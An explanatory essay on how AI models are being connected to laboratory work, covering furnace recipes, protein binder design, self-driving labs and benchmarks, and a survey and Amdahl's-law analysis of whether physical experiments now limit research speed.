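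The hints also show that an expert could put this piece of judgement into a sentence. But the expert who wrote the hint already knew which mistake the model had made. A scientist running a new experiment would have to give the right hint before anyone knew what was going wrong. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a larger test of the first half of this skill, with 100 tasks on reading raw results from routine laboratory work. OpenAI built it partly because tests based on published figures can miss the ambiguity of everyday results. Bisht and colleagues found much the same gap in the papers that models learn from.

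## Language models connected to laboratory equipment

The novices in the trial had to carry out a model's advice by hand. A machine can follow written instructions more exactly, and in 2026 several teams let language models send instructions to laboratory equipment. In one project, a model worked out the settings for a furnace, which then grew three different semiconductors, each on the first attempt.

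### A recipe for one particular furnace

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) describes this project, which Google carried out with Haozhe Wang's laboratory at Duke University. The semiconductors were molybdenum disulfide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide. A single layer of any of them is three atoms thick, so they are candidates for very small transistors.

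The laboratory grows such layers by chemical vapour deposition. The starting materials turn to vapour in a hot furnace, a stream of gas carries the vapour over a heated surface, and a thin crystal forms there. Researchers can set the temperature, pressure and gas flow from outside. But chemicallygeeky explains in *Frustratingly complex* that conditions inside the chamber vary steeply from place to place and mostly can't be measured.

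Wang told the journalist 孙 (2026), in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI*, that published results often depend on a laboratory's own equipment, modifications and habits. A recipe that works in one furnace may therefore fail in another. Students in the group would compare the conditions from different papers and try them one by one, which could take months.

For the three semiconductors, the work was divided roughly like this:

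| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choose the material and describe the laboratory's conditions | People |
| Compare published recipes and adapt them to this furnace | Model (Gemini 3 Deep Think) |
| Send the settings to the equipment | Model |
| Load the samples | People |
| Heat the materials and run the gas | Furnace |
| Examine what grew | People, with measuring instruments |

According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the model cut the time needed to develop a recipe from days to minutes. Wang's group already had some practice with the model, having used it for crystal growth, according to Google's earlier announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*.

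Success here meant growing a single layer of the right material, whether or not it was good enough for a chip. TechFeed reports that crystals from the fast recipes were smaller and less uniform than those from optimised ones, and that Samuel Schmidgall, the lead author, doesn't know whether the recipes would work in other laboratories.

Three successes in three attempts are also a small sample. If such recipes worked only 37% of the time, all three would still succeed about 5% of the time ($0.37^3 \approx 0.05$). The three materials are closely related chemically and among the most studied of their kind, so the model had plenty of literature to draw on.

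The team progressed more slowly with a less familiar material, an MXene. MXenes are layered compounds of metal and carbon or nitrogen. Chemists usually make them by etching with harmful chemicals. Growing one from vapour normally requires titanium tetrachloride, a toxic liquid that reacts violently with air. Co-Scientist, Google's system of several cooperating Gemini agents, suggested instead using hexachloroethane, a powder that is fairly stable in air. It then generated more than 200 recipes, and after about 25 experiments the researchers saw the signal they were looking for.

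Wang recalls that nobody cheered, because one peak in a measurement doesn't establish what a material is. The product is layered and resembles the intended MXene in important ways, but Schmidgall and colleagues say further experiments must confirm its atomic structure.

The MXene work is more informative about feedback than the three semiconductors are, because it included failed runs to learn from. The semiconductor recipes worked on the first try, which shows that the model could apply existing knowledge to a particular furnace, but not that it could recover from a bad first result. Wang says the process is not a fully closed loop, because people remain so important in it.

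### Knowledge or many measurements

Most self-driving laboratories choose their settings in a different way, by Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model predicts the result for every possible setting, along with how uncertain each prediction is. One common rule is to try next the setting $x$ with the highest value of

$$\mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the predicted result, $\sigma(x)$ is its uncertainty and $\kappa$ determines how adventurous the search is. Suppose one temperature has a predicted yield of 90% with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has 85% with an uncertainty of 10. With $\kappa = 1$ the values are 92 and 95, so the laboratory tries the second temperature. If the result is disappointing, the uncertainty there shrinks and the search moves elsewhere.

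This method needs many experiments but no knowledge of chemistry. Kang Wenbin, a mechanical engineer at City University of Hong Kong, told 孙 that the Duke approach instead gets its settings directly from what the language model has learned about such processes. Kang thinks this could improve efficiency enormously if the result holds up.

Automating the measurements also saves people's time. The University of Chicago's *Fully automated lab system learns to grow materials on its own* describes a system that makes thin films of metals such as silver, measures each film and passes the result to a machine-learning model, which chooses the next settings. Nobody has to load or examine samples between attempts. No language model controls that system, but an engineer could add one to suggest where the search should start.

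### How a model's text reaches a machine

Laboratory instruments from different manufacturers use incompatible commands. Engineers increasingly connect language models to them with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024. It was not designed for laboratories in particular, and the same standard connects models to email or databases. With a furnace, it works roughly like this:

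1. An engineer writes a small program, called a server, for the furnace. It lists the operations that the model may use, such as setting a temperature, and states which inputs each one needs.
2. The harness puts this list into the model's context window.
3. The model writes a request, for example to heat the second zone to 750 °C at 20 °C per minute.
4. The server checks the request and translates it into the furnace's own commands.
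5. The server sends back a reading or an error message as text, and the model decides what to do next.

Once someone has written the server, any model that supports the standard can use the furnace. But the standard mainly specifies the format of the messages. A request for 7,500 °C can be correctly formatted, so the engineer has to add the furnace's limits.

The laboratory system in *Embodied Science Agents* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind Prove2Me) uses MCP with several such safeguards. It checks each request against the device's physical limits, abandons operations that take too long and has a separate channel for emergency stops. Google Research's VERID framework, introduced in October 2026, keeps a digital copy of the laboratory that tracks the robot arm, reagent volumes and supplies, so an agent can rehearse an operation in the copy before carrying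 it out.

These checks partially verify a request. They can detect one that would overfill a flask, but not one that would add the wrong liquid for the experiment.

### Protein designs that other laboratories test

A model can also send designs to a company that tests them, so it doesn't need to control any equipment itself. This suits proteins well, because a protein's design is just a sequence of letters, one for each amino acid.

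机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a large project of this kind, which aimed to develop a treatment against a toxin. Claude generated 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. Screening left 211 of them, about one in 1,500, for laboratory testing, and 17 of those (8%) met Anthropic's standard for binding to a target. Anthropic noted that a protein that binds must still be shown to be active and usable as a drug.

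At a guess of 50 tokens each, the designs come to 16 million tokens, 16 times what a million-token context window can hold. This hardly matters, because a program can store and rank the designs without the language model reading most of them.

*How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes another campaign more fully. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, designed small proteins to bind to 15 targets. The models chose where on each target to attach, ran specialised programs that propose and predict protein structures, improved the candidates over several rounds and picked the most promising. In the largest sessions they had 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours of computing on H100 chips, enough to run about 260 chips for the full 48 hours.

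People chose the targets, wrote a prompt of about 30,000 tokens, approved requests for network access and ordered the finished designs. They gave no scientific advice after the work began. Two companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made the proteins and tested them.

Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound to their targets. The typical rate in such campaigns is 10 to 15%, but rates vary so much between targets that this comparison is only approximate. Adaptyv Bio had held a public design competition for one of the targets, the protein RBX1. In Mythos Preview's single-target sessions, 40% of the designs against RBX1 bound, compared with 3.7% of the competition entries. None of the 90 designs against maltose-binding protein was confirmed to bind.

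Binding is a matter of degree. If a target is mixed with a binder at concentration $c$, the share of the target that has a binder attached is about

$$\frac{c}{c + K_D}$$

where $K_D$ is the dissociation constant, a measure of how easily the two come apart. Anthropic counts a $K_D$ below 10 nanomolar as high affinity. At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, a binder with a $K_D$ of 10 covers half of the target, while one with a $K_D$ of 1,000 covers only 1%. Claude produced high-affinity binders for at least six targets, so many of the successful designs on other targets were probably too weak to be useful as they stood.

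The 27% success rate is impressive for a designer, but 966 proteins still failed in the laboratory after passing every one of Claude's computer checks. No amount of further reading would have revealed which ones would fail. The measurements sometimes failed too. Anthropic left out a sixteenth target because the protein clumped together and stuck to things it shouldn't have.

Testing was much slower than designing. Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* reports testing 1,260 proteins in less than three weeks. At that pace, testing all 318,000 designs from the other project would take about 14 years, which is why the screening matters so much.

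Adaptyv Bio describes the future of such work as three layers: a general model that plans, specialised models that design, and an automated laboratory that measures. Adaptyv Bio sells the third layer, so it has a commercial interest in this picture, but the August campaign did work that way. The campaign lacked only feedback, because Claude finished its designs before any laboratory results came back and so couldn't learn from the failures.

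### Jams, spills and students on call

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, has been running for three years. Its robots mix powders, bake them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays, and software uses each result to choose the next experiment. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the lab works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

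The laboratory can stop when a rack jams, a sample spills or a starting material runs out, because the robots can't always reset themselves. A graduate student then gets an alert in the middle of the night, logs in from bed, checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem. Early on, the team also had to attach a fake finger to one machine because the robots had no other way to press its start button.

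A laboratory that runs without anyone in the room still needs people for some of the physical work, but much less than before. One student on call can look after equipment that performs far more experiments than the student could do by hand, and many repairs evidently don't require touching anything.

Machines wear out, and a device that measured correctly in March may be slightly off by June. An undetected error like this is more dangerous than a jam, which stops the work until someone notices, because the device can keep producing wrong data that the software then uses to choose further experiments.

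### The A-Lab's new materials

A dispute about the A-Lab's first major result was about how to interpret the data, not how the robots handled materials. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Gerbrand Ceder's team reported that the laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials.

Their main objection was that the automatic analysis had not properly accounted for disorder among the metal atoms. In many of the predicted materials, two kinds of metal atom sit in separate, regular positions. If the atoms instead mix at random over the same positions, the result is often a compound that chemists already know. The X-ray patterns of the ordered and disordered versions can differ by only a few weak peaks. *Nature* later published a correction.

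The robots had made real powders, and most of the measurements were probably fine, but the laboratory lacked a dependable way to interpret them. That makes the Duke team's caution about its MXene seem wiser, since another material could also have a layered structure and a matching peak.

Current language models did not analyse those patterns, so the episode provides little evidence about these models. It does show that connecting a planner to robots and instruments does not guarantee that results will be verified well.

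### Planners that never touch anything

Two papers from 2026 argue that sending instructions to machines is not enough. *Embodied Science* (Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) divides existing systems into language models that reason well but leave the experiments to people, and automated laboratories that carry out experiments well but have little understanding of them. When an experiment fails, such a laboratory adjusts its settings without checking whether the hypothesis was wrong.

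Zhuang and colleagues argue that joining a system from each group won't solve the problem, because scientific discovery needs perception, reasoning and action in a single loop. A scientist who sees a strange reading may measure again, recalibrate the instrument or switch to another method. A model that receives only a tidy table of results can't do this, because the strange reading may no longer be in the table.

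Chen and colleagues took the argument further in November. They write that today's self-driving laboratories "think about experiments, but do not experience them". Their objection has three parts:

1. The planner takes its instructions from patterns in the literature. It may choose a stirring speed that makes the liquid splash, because papers rarely mention splashing.
2. The planner can't see a spill, and the robot that caused it can't reason about what to do. A small accident can therefore ruin the whole run.
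3. The system may find better chemical settings, but its handling doesn't improve with practice. Its thousandth titration (a measurement made by adding one liquid to another drop by drop) is no better than its first.

The third part is the argument from tacit knowledge in a form that applies to machines.

Chen and colleagues built a system meant to avoid these problems. A language model plans the experiment using stored records of earlier experiments, Bayesian optimisation picks the settings, and a two-armed robot operates ordinary laboratory instruments. They tested it on treating wastewater that contained a red dye, a task with more than 200 million possible combinations of settings. Over 15 rounds without human intervention, the share of light passing through the treated water rose from 82% to 99.7%.

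The improvement in dye removal is larger than these figures suggest. The concentration of a dye is proportional to its absorbance, which is $-\log_{10} T$ if $T$ is the share of light that gets through. The absorbance fell from 0.086 to 0.0013, so

$$1 - \frac{0.0013}{0.086} \approx 0.985$$

and the treated water contained 98.5% less dye than at the start of the search.

### How well the objection holds up

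The furnace experiment is some evidence against the first part of the objection. Gemini had never handled the furnace, and its recipes came largely from the literature, but they worked. It had information about this laboratory's conditions, which is the kind of information that Chen and colleagues say such plans lack. The students didn't have much to feel or see either, because nobody can directly observe the conditions inside the chamber. A body gives a scientist less of an advantage when the important events happen inside a closed machine.

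Models can also interpret data that isn't arranged in tidy tables. In its August post, Anthropic reported giving Claude Opus 5 the raw files from two instruments that chemists use to check a compound's identity and purity. The model worked out an undocumented file format and returned results in 23 and 19 minutes. It put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's own figure of 96.33%.

Claude also suggested another measurement. It noticed four broad peaks, probably from hydrogen atoms attached to nitrogen or oxygen, and proposed adding heavy water, which should make such peaks shrink or disappear. The laboratory had independently done this. Given the new data, Claude first reported that all four peaks had vanished, then checked its work and corrected the number to two. Choosing what to measure next is a large part of what Zhuang and colleagues mean by perception. The sample was routine,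 though, and a person had to run the instrument.

Wang's group has gone further by connecting a language model and image-recognition software to a microscope. Together they find the samples, move the field of view, take pictures and select the best crystals. The model selects where to point the microscope, the part of sensing that people usually did themselves.

Failing to improve over a thousand titrations seems less serious than it sounds, because a good titration machine is precise from the first day. Human beginners improve with practice because they start out clumsy. The machine needs to stay precise as its parts wear, and to detect when it no longer is. Practice matters more for tasks that differ every time, such as picking up a soft tissue sample or scraping a sticky powder out of a jar.

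Chen and colleagues' results don't quite show learning through practice either. The water became clearer because the system found better chemical settings, not because the robot's handling improved over the 15 rounds. The robot could cope when someone moved the instruments, which is an advance over robots that repeat fixed movements, but it could do this because its developers had trained it to connect what its cameras see with how its arms move.

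AISLE (AI Scientists' Last Exam), a benchmark described by 机器之心, supports the objection more strongly. It connects language models to automated laboratories and has them plan real experiments, such as adjusting an acidity-sensitive formula. In the first round, the models ran 4,079 experiments at two sites. GPT-5.5 scored highest among the models that completed the ranking, with 41.19 points out of 100. On tasks that also imposed safety rules, no model achieved a single full pass, and performance fell with the newer GPT-6 Astra.

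These experiments took 11 minutes on average, so the models got feedback quickly, and they did not have to move anything themselves. Connecting them to equipment was evidently not enough. Zhuang and colleagues predicted roughly this, but their explanation may be wrong. The tasks required the models to plan within a budget, obey constraints and cope with changes in the equipment, so weak judgement could produce the same scores as a lack of physical experience. Testing a trained chemist on the same tasks with the same remote controls would help, because if the chemist also scored 41, the low scores would be due to the interface.

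Language models are also getting better at controlling robots directly. On a simulated robotics test that Anthropic ran, Claude Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score. In a laboratory, however, a language model doesn't need to control each of a robot's joints. It can send an instruction to move a vial from one rack to another and leave the movement to a smaller model trained for that purpose, as in Chen and colleagues' system. If the smaller model relays information from its cameras, the language model can detect a spill.

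Zhuang and colleagues propose a demanding standard for autonomous discovery. A system has to complete several full cycles, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, over a long time and with minimal human help. The table compares the projects by this standard.

| Project | Cycles of feedback from real experiments | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors at Duke | None needed | Chose the materials, loaded the samples |
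| MXene at Duke | About 25 experiments | Loaded the samples, gave feedback |
| Claude's August proteins | None during the design work | Chose the targets, ordered the tests |
| A-Lab | Continuous | Set the direction, repaired the equipment |
| Wastewater system | 15 rounds | Chose the problem |

None of the five meets the standard yet, though each part of the cycle now works in at least one system. The wastewater system comes closest, but it was optimising a known process towards a fixed goal and never had to give up a hypothesis. The MXene project involved a more open question and needed people throughout. Zhuang and colleagues listed Google's Co-Scientist in March as an example of a system that only reasons, but five months later it was suggesting recipes for a real furnace.

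### Which experiments a model can reach

Kang expects the first changes in fields where instruments or robots can easily do the experimental work, and names thin films, two-dimensional materials and semiconductor process development. The evidence so far supports this. Models can most easily run experiments that take place inside a machine that accepts digital settings, end with a standard measurement, and waste little when they fail. Routine purity tests and many reactions in solution fit this description.

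Language models can also order experiments that a company offers as a standard service, whether robots or people do the work. The model needs only a budget and a design it can send as a file. Tests of protein binding are the clearest example. Lacking a body makes almost no difference for these tests, because many human protein designers would send their designs to the same companies.

Making a material for the first time is harder. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests whether models can find new materials that conduct heat well and could help cool stacked computer chips. GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of 4.0 materials per run that looked good in computer calculations. Only one of its materials had a plausible route for making it, and the six other models found none that did. Discovered Materials is trying to make the materials in its own laboratory. A new material may need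 a procedure that no existing machine can carry out, and then someone has to build or modify the equipment.

Work with living cells falls in between. Robots can already do some routine cell culture, and Chen and colleagues cite a two-armed system that does so autonomously. But finding out why a culture keeps dying is still more likely to require a person, who might notice, for example, that the incubator door doesn't close properly.

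A prediction can sometimes replace part of an experiment. Co-Scientist predicted the patterns that colonies of engineered bacteria form at different concentrations of a chemical. According to TechFeed, three of the four predicted features matched unpublished laboratory results. But the concentrations were between ones the researchers had already tested. The researchers acknowledge that the method does not extend to entirely new systems.

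A model connected only to laboratory machines still cannot carry out experiments on animals. Someone has to hold a struggling mouse, give the injection, perform surgery and recognise when an animal is in pain. Animals vary much more than vials do, and a robot's mistake could cause suffering as well as spoil the data. In many countries the law also requires trained and authorised people to do this work. Cameras can already monitor animals in their cages, and a model could analyse the recordings, but this covers only a small part of a typical study.

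A model can still design an animal study and have qualified staff carry it out. Claude's protein designs are approaching this stage. Some of the proteins that Opus 4.8 designed against TNFα, a signalling protein involved in inflammation, bind the human, monkey and mouse versions, so researchers can test the same protein in animals before trying it in people. The design took Claude at most two days, but testing whether the protein reduces inflammation in a mouse, or causes harm over several months, will take as long as the mouse's body needs to respond.

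## Where research is now held up: a survey of 637 scientists

Many scientists now have more ideas than they can test. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 active scientists in the US and the UK. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

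The researchers work mostly at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Besides the survey, they analysed about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini and compiled an inventory of 2,690 specialised scientific models, such as AlphaFold.

DeepTech, a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) that about 360,000 of the Gemini conversations probably concerned real research. Data analysis and modelling made up 42% of these. The specialised models are mostly used for other tasks, such as predicting a protein's structure, so a biologist might use AlphaFold for the prediction and Gemini for the code that processes it. Only the survey provides much information about delays, because conversation logs don't record what scientists do away from the keyboard.

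### Time saved and time spent checking

About three quarters of the scientists said that AI saves them time. Those who reported a net saving gained an average of 6.9 hours a week, according to THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). If the other quarter saved nothing, the average for everyone would be about 5.2 hours.

They put most of this time back into research. DeepTech reports that about a fifth of it went into experiments and data collection. That would add 1.4 hours a week to the nearly eight that researchers in many fields already spend on such work. So faster desk work can speed up experiments a little, because the same people do both.

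In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu says that 89% of the scientists who save time with the models spend more than a tenth of that time checking the output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Someone who saves 6.9 hours and spends a quarter of that on checking, about 1.7 hours, would still gain about 5.2 hours.

Checking differs by field. A programmer can run the code, but a biologist may have to make a predicted protein and test it. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that scientists in health and the life sciences spent the largest share of their saved time on checking. Where an experiment is the only real check, the time spent checking partly overlaps with the downstream bottleneck.

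### What the bottleneck figures mean

When asked what held their research up most, 24% of the scientists named physical experiments and data collection, the most common answer. In the physical sciences and engineering, the figure was 30%. But about three quarters of the whole sample named something else. Research done entirely on computers has its own constraints, which Codreanu told Gamble include computing power, expensive simulations and good data.

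A bottleneck that has moved downstream can also be a sign of progress. If AI makes data analysis faster, some later stage becomes the slowest even if it takes no longer than before. DeepTech gives the example of a group that used to have ten promising ideas a month and could test eight. With AI it has 100 ideas and can test ten. Its backlog grows by 90 ideas a month, but it tests 25% more ideas than before and has far more to choose from.

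Whether the backlog represents lost discoveries depends on how good the ideas are. Codreanu and colleagues did not measure their quality, though Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering.

### How far to trust the survey

The scientists came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Only about 7% said they use AI rarely or never. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a 2025 global survey in which 58% of researchers used AI in their work, up from 37% a year earlier. Growth in AI use probably explains some of the gap, and the two surveys also covered different countries.

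The time savings are also the scientists' own estimates, and people are often bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR found in 2025 that experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. Current tools are much better, so a real saving is more likely now, but the 6.9-hour estimate could still be far from the true figure.

Google sells Gemini and has an interest in showing that it helps scientists, though it did publish some unflattering results, including the time spent checking. The usage data also come from only one company's products, which is a more basic problem. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Data analysis came first in Google's data, so the ranking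 seems to depend on the product, the users or how researchers sort the messages.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a randomised trial, which avoids much of the trouble with self-selected users. The company gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists free use of Claude Code for two months. Six months after the trial began, this group had 14% more new empirical projects than the control group but had not produced more papers, counting both submissions and papers posted online.

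Six months is a short time to produce a paper, so some of the extra projects may still lead to publications. But researchers started more work without finishing more, which closely resembles the growing backlog in the survey. The models' lack of a body is unlikely to explain this, since quantitative social scientists rarely need a wet lab. They still have to interpret results, write, and wait for co-authors.

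### Why a faster desk may not mean faster science

The gain from speeding up one part of a job depends on how much of the total time that part takes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers with several processors in 1967. If desk work takes up a share $p$ of a project and becomes $k$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

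$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+\dfrac{p}{k}}$$

A cell-biology project might last 100 weeks, with 40 spent on reading, analysis and writing and 60 on laboratory work. If AI made the desk work ten times faster, that part would take four weeks and the whole project 64, so it would be finished 1.56 times as fast. An astronomer who works from archives might spend 95 weeks at a desk and five waiting for a new observation. With the same help, that project would take 14.5 weeks and be finished 6.9 times as fast.

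| Desk work becomes | Cell biology (40% desk work) | Archive astronomy (95% desk work) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.25 times as fast | 1.9 times as fast |
| 10 times faster | 1.56 | 6.9 |
| 100 times faster | 1.66 | 16.8 |
| instantaneous | 1.67 | 20 |

The last row gives the maximum speedup, $1/(1-p)$. Once the biologist's desk work is ten times faster, even a perfect model could save only four more weeks. The astronomer would still gain a great deal from better models.

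Real figures on how researchers divide their time are hard to find, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that data analysis takes 27.6% of it. If data analysis took no time and nothing else changed, research would be only 1.38 times as fast. Large gains therefore require AI to speed up most parts of the work, including writing and choosing what to study.

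The estimate comes from Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), a study of about 207,000 research sessions that also models how much AI could increase scientific output. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with AI's current abilities, and would rise up to 15- or 16-fold if AI carried out every non-physical step. These figures are scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. If Anthropic's model were as simple as Amdahl's law, a 16-fold ceiling would mean physical steps take about 6% of the time.

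Surveys of working hours can overstate how much a project could speed up, because they leave out time spent waiting. If experiments take eight hours of a 40-hour week, or 20%, this suggests that a project could go at most five times faster, even if all other work took no time. But a biologist may spend one hour feeding cells and then wait a week for them to grow, so the ceiling for that project could be far lower. The biologist can work on something else during the wait, so a laboratory's total output may grow more than the speed of any single project.

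### A hypothesis in two days and a drug in eleven years

AI can now produce some hypotheses very quickly. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a Google DeepMind essay based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, gives the example of José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance, and had not yet published the answer.

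In 2024 Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned a ranked list of five possible explanations. The top one was his team's own hypothesis, that some superbugs acquire tails from viruses and use them to jump between host species. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

This is impressive, but the team's decade covered more work than Co-Scientist's two days. The team found the hypothesis and gathered evidence for it, while Co-Scientist only proposed the hypothesis. If half of a ten-year project went into finding the hypothesis, getting it in two days would make that half about 900 times faster, but the project would still take five years.

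Penadés also wrote his question after years of work on the problem, and might not have been able to put it so well at the start. A single success that the developer chose to publicise is weak evidence of how often the top-ranked explanation is right.

Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Co-Scientist and a similar system called Robin did in hours what would usually take a team weeks or months of reading, refining hypotheses and interpreting data. Saving a few months matters less in a project that lasts ten years.

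Drug development shows this most clearly. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. The company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial on 9 September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

Insilico began the rentosertib project around 2019 and has said that it took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate drug. If regulators approve the drug in 2030, the whole process will have taken about 11 years, and those 18 months will be about 14% of it. If a model had done that part in an afternoon, the process would still have taken about nine and a half years, making it only 1.16 times as fast.

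### Whether AI can reduce the number of tests

Amdahl's law treats the amount of laboratory work as fixed. If AI helps scientists choose better experiments, they need fewer of them, and the speedup can exceed the law's ceiling. Suppose the biologist's 60 weeks in the laboratory consist of ten consecutive six-week tests. If five well-chosen tests of the same length are enough and the desk work is ten times faster, the project takes 34 weeks instead of 100. That is 2.9 times as fast, compared with a ceiling of 1.67.

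Some evidence suggests that AI can do this. Gary Peltz at Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. Google DeepMind reports that he picked two candidates from his own knowledge and reading, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted liver cell regeneration.

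Five drugs are far too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than Peltz. Co-Scientist picked three of the five, and three random picks would have a 30% chance of including both drugs that worked. Claude's 1,320 protein designs are better evidence. Their success rate was 27%, so a laboratory would need to test about four designs to find a binder, instead of the usual seven to ten.

Simulations can also replace some experiments. A biologist who needs only a rough idea of a protein's shape can often use AlphaFold's prediction instead of spending months measuring it. But someone first has to do enough experiments to build the simulation. Hall notes that simulating larger and more complex experiments requires more complex models, and that the data for training those models are hard to get.

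Models may also be poor at discarding bad ideas. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists judged hypotheses related to their own papers, some of them AI-generated, for novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true. If the title is accurate, AI won't shorten a backlog much. The agents tested on real laboratory decisions had a similar weakness, since none met any of the criteria about which experiment should come first. Codreanu is more optimistic and thinks AI could help score hypotheses by feasibility, novelty and expected value, though people would still have to decide how to weigh these.

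Even a well-chosen experiment may not settle the question. Fang, Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, point out that biomedical tests are slow, costly and only partly informative. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is true and a test gives the right answer 80% of the time. After a positive result, the chance that the hypothesis is true is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 31\%$$

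A second, independent positive result raises it to only 64%. By contrast, a computer check of a mathematical proof shows at once whether the proof is correct, so a mathematician can tolerate many more bad ideas.

Scientists may also avoid the problem by choosing questions that are easier to test. DeepTech reports that nearly half of those surveyed said AI pushes them towards safer, incremental projects with plenty of data and clear standards of success. Fewer than three in ten said it made them more willing to try risky, unexplored topics. Choosing safer projects could raise the success rate of experiments while making each success less important.

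### How much of the delay a body would remove

The survey can't show how much delay comes from the models' lack of a body, because its most common answer combines physical experiments with data collection. That answer could include both a chemist who needs help with lab work and an epidemiologist who has to wait five years to see who falls ill. A robot might solve the chemist's problem, but not the epidemiologist's.

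Suppose that of the 60 weeks the biologist's project spends in the laboratory, people spend 15 handling samples and 45 waiting for cells to grow, for deliveries or for a turn on a shared instrument. With desk work ten times faster, the project would take 64 weeks. If the model also had a robot body that could handle samples instantly, the project would take 49 weeks, 45 of them spent waiting.

These proportions are made up, and they would be different for a project with a lot of delicate handwork. But a human scientist would also need the 15 weeks. Compared with that scientist, a model that directs a good technician mainly loses the time spent passing instructions and results back and forth, and any information the technician fails to notice or report.

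| Cause of delay | Would a robot body help the model? | Does it also delay human scientists? |
|---|---|---|
| Handling samples and instruments | Yes, for tasks that robots can do | Yes |
| Passing instructions and results to a person | Yes | Yes, if they direct others |
| Growth, reactions and the course of a disease | No | Yes |
| Too little money or equipment | Only if robots make experiments cheaper | Yes |
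| Ethics review and drug approval | No | Yes |

Google DeepMind's essay acknowledges that automation "cannot rush nature's clock". Cells need time to grow and reactions need time to finish. But a hundred dishes of cells grow as quickly as one, so a laboratory with enough space can test many independent ideas in the same time. This doesn't work when each experiment depends on the result of the last one, as it often does when scientists try to find out why something happens.

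Money largely determines how many experiments can run side by side. The US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million for an automated laboratory intended to make and test more than 300,000 proteins in four years, according to DeepTech. If the grant covered the full cost, that would be about $67 per protein. Most experiments are much harder to run so cheaply. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only limited kinds of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that they can be prohibitively expensive.

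Giving AI systems more senses could help science even if it does little to speed up research. Physics World reports that Evans and colleagues worry that AI draws research towards topics that already have a lot of data. They want AI systems to expand scientists' "sensory and experimental capacity" so that people can gather new kinds of data from places they couldn't reach before. By gathering such data, a deep-sea robot might contribute more to science than a lab robot that handles test tubes slightly faster than a student.

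Clinical trials would change least. The doctors in the rentosertib trial have to recruit patients, treat them and follow them long enough to see whether their lungs get worse or side effects appear. AI might help them find suitable patients or write the application for approval sooner. Better predictions of a drug's long-term effects from early measurements could shorten the trials, but researchers would first need long trials to show that the predictions hold.
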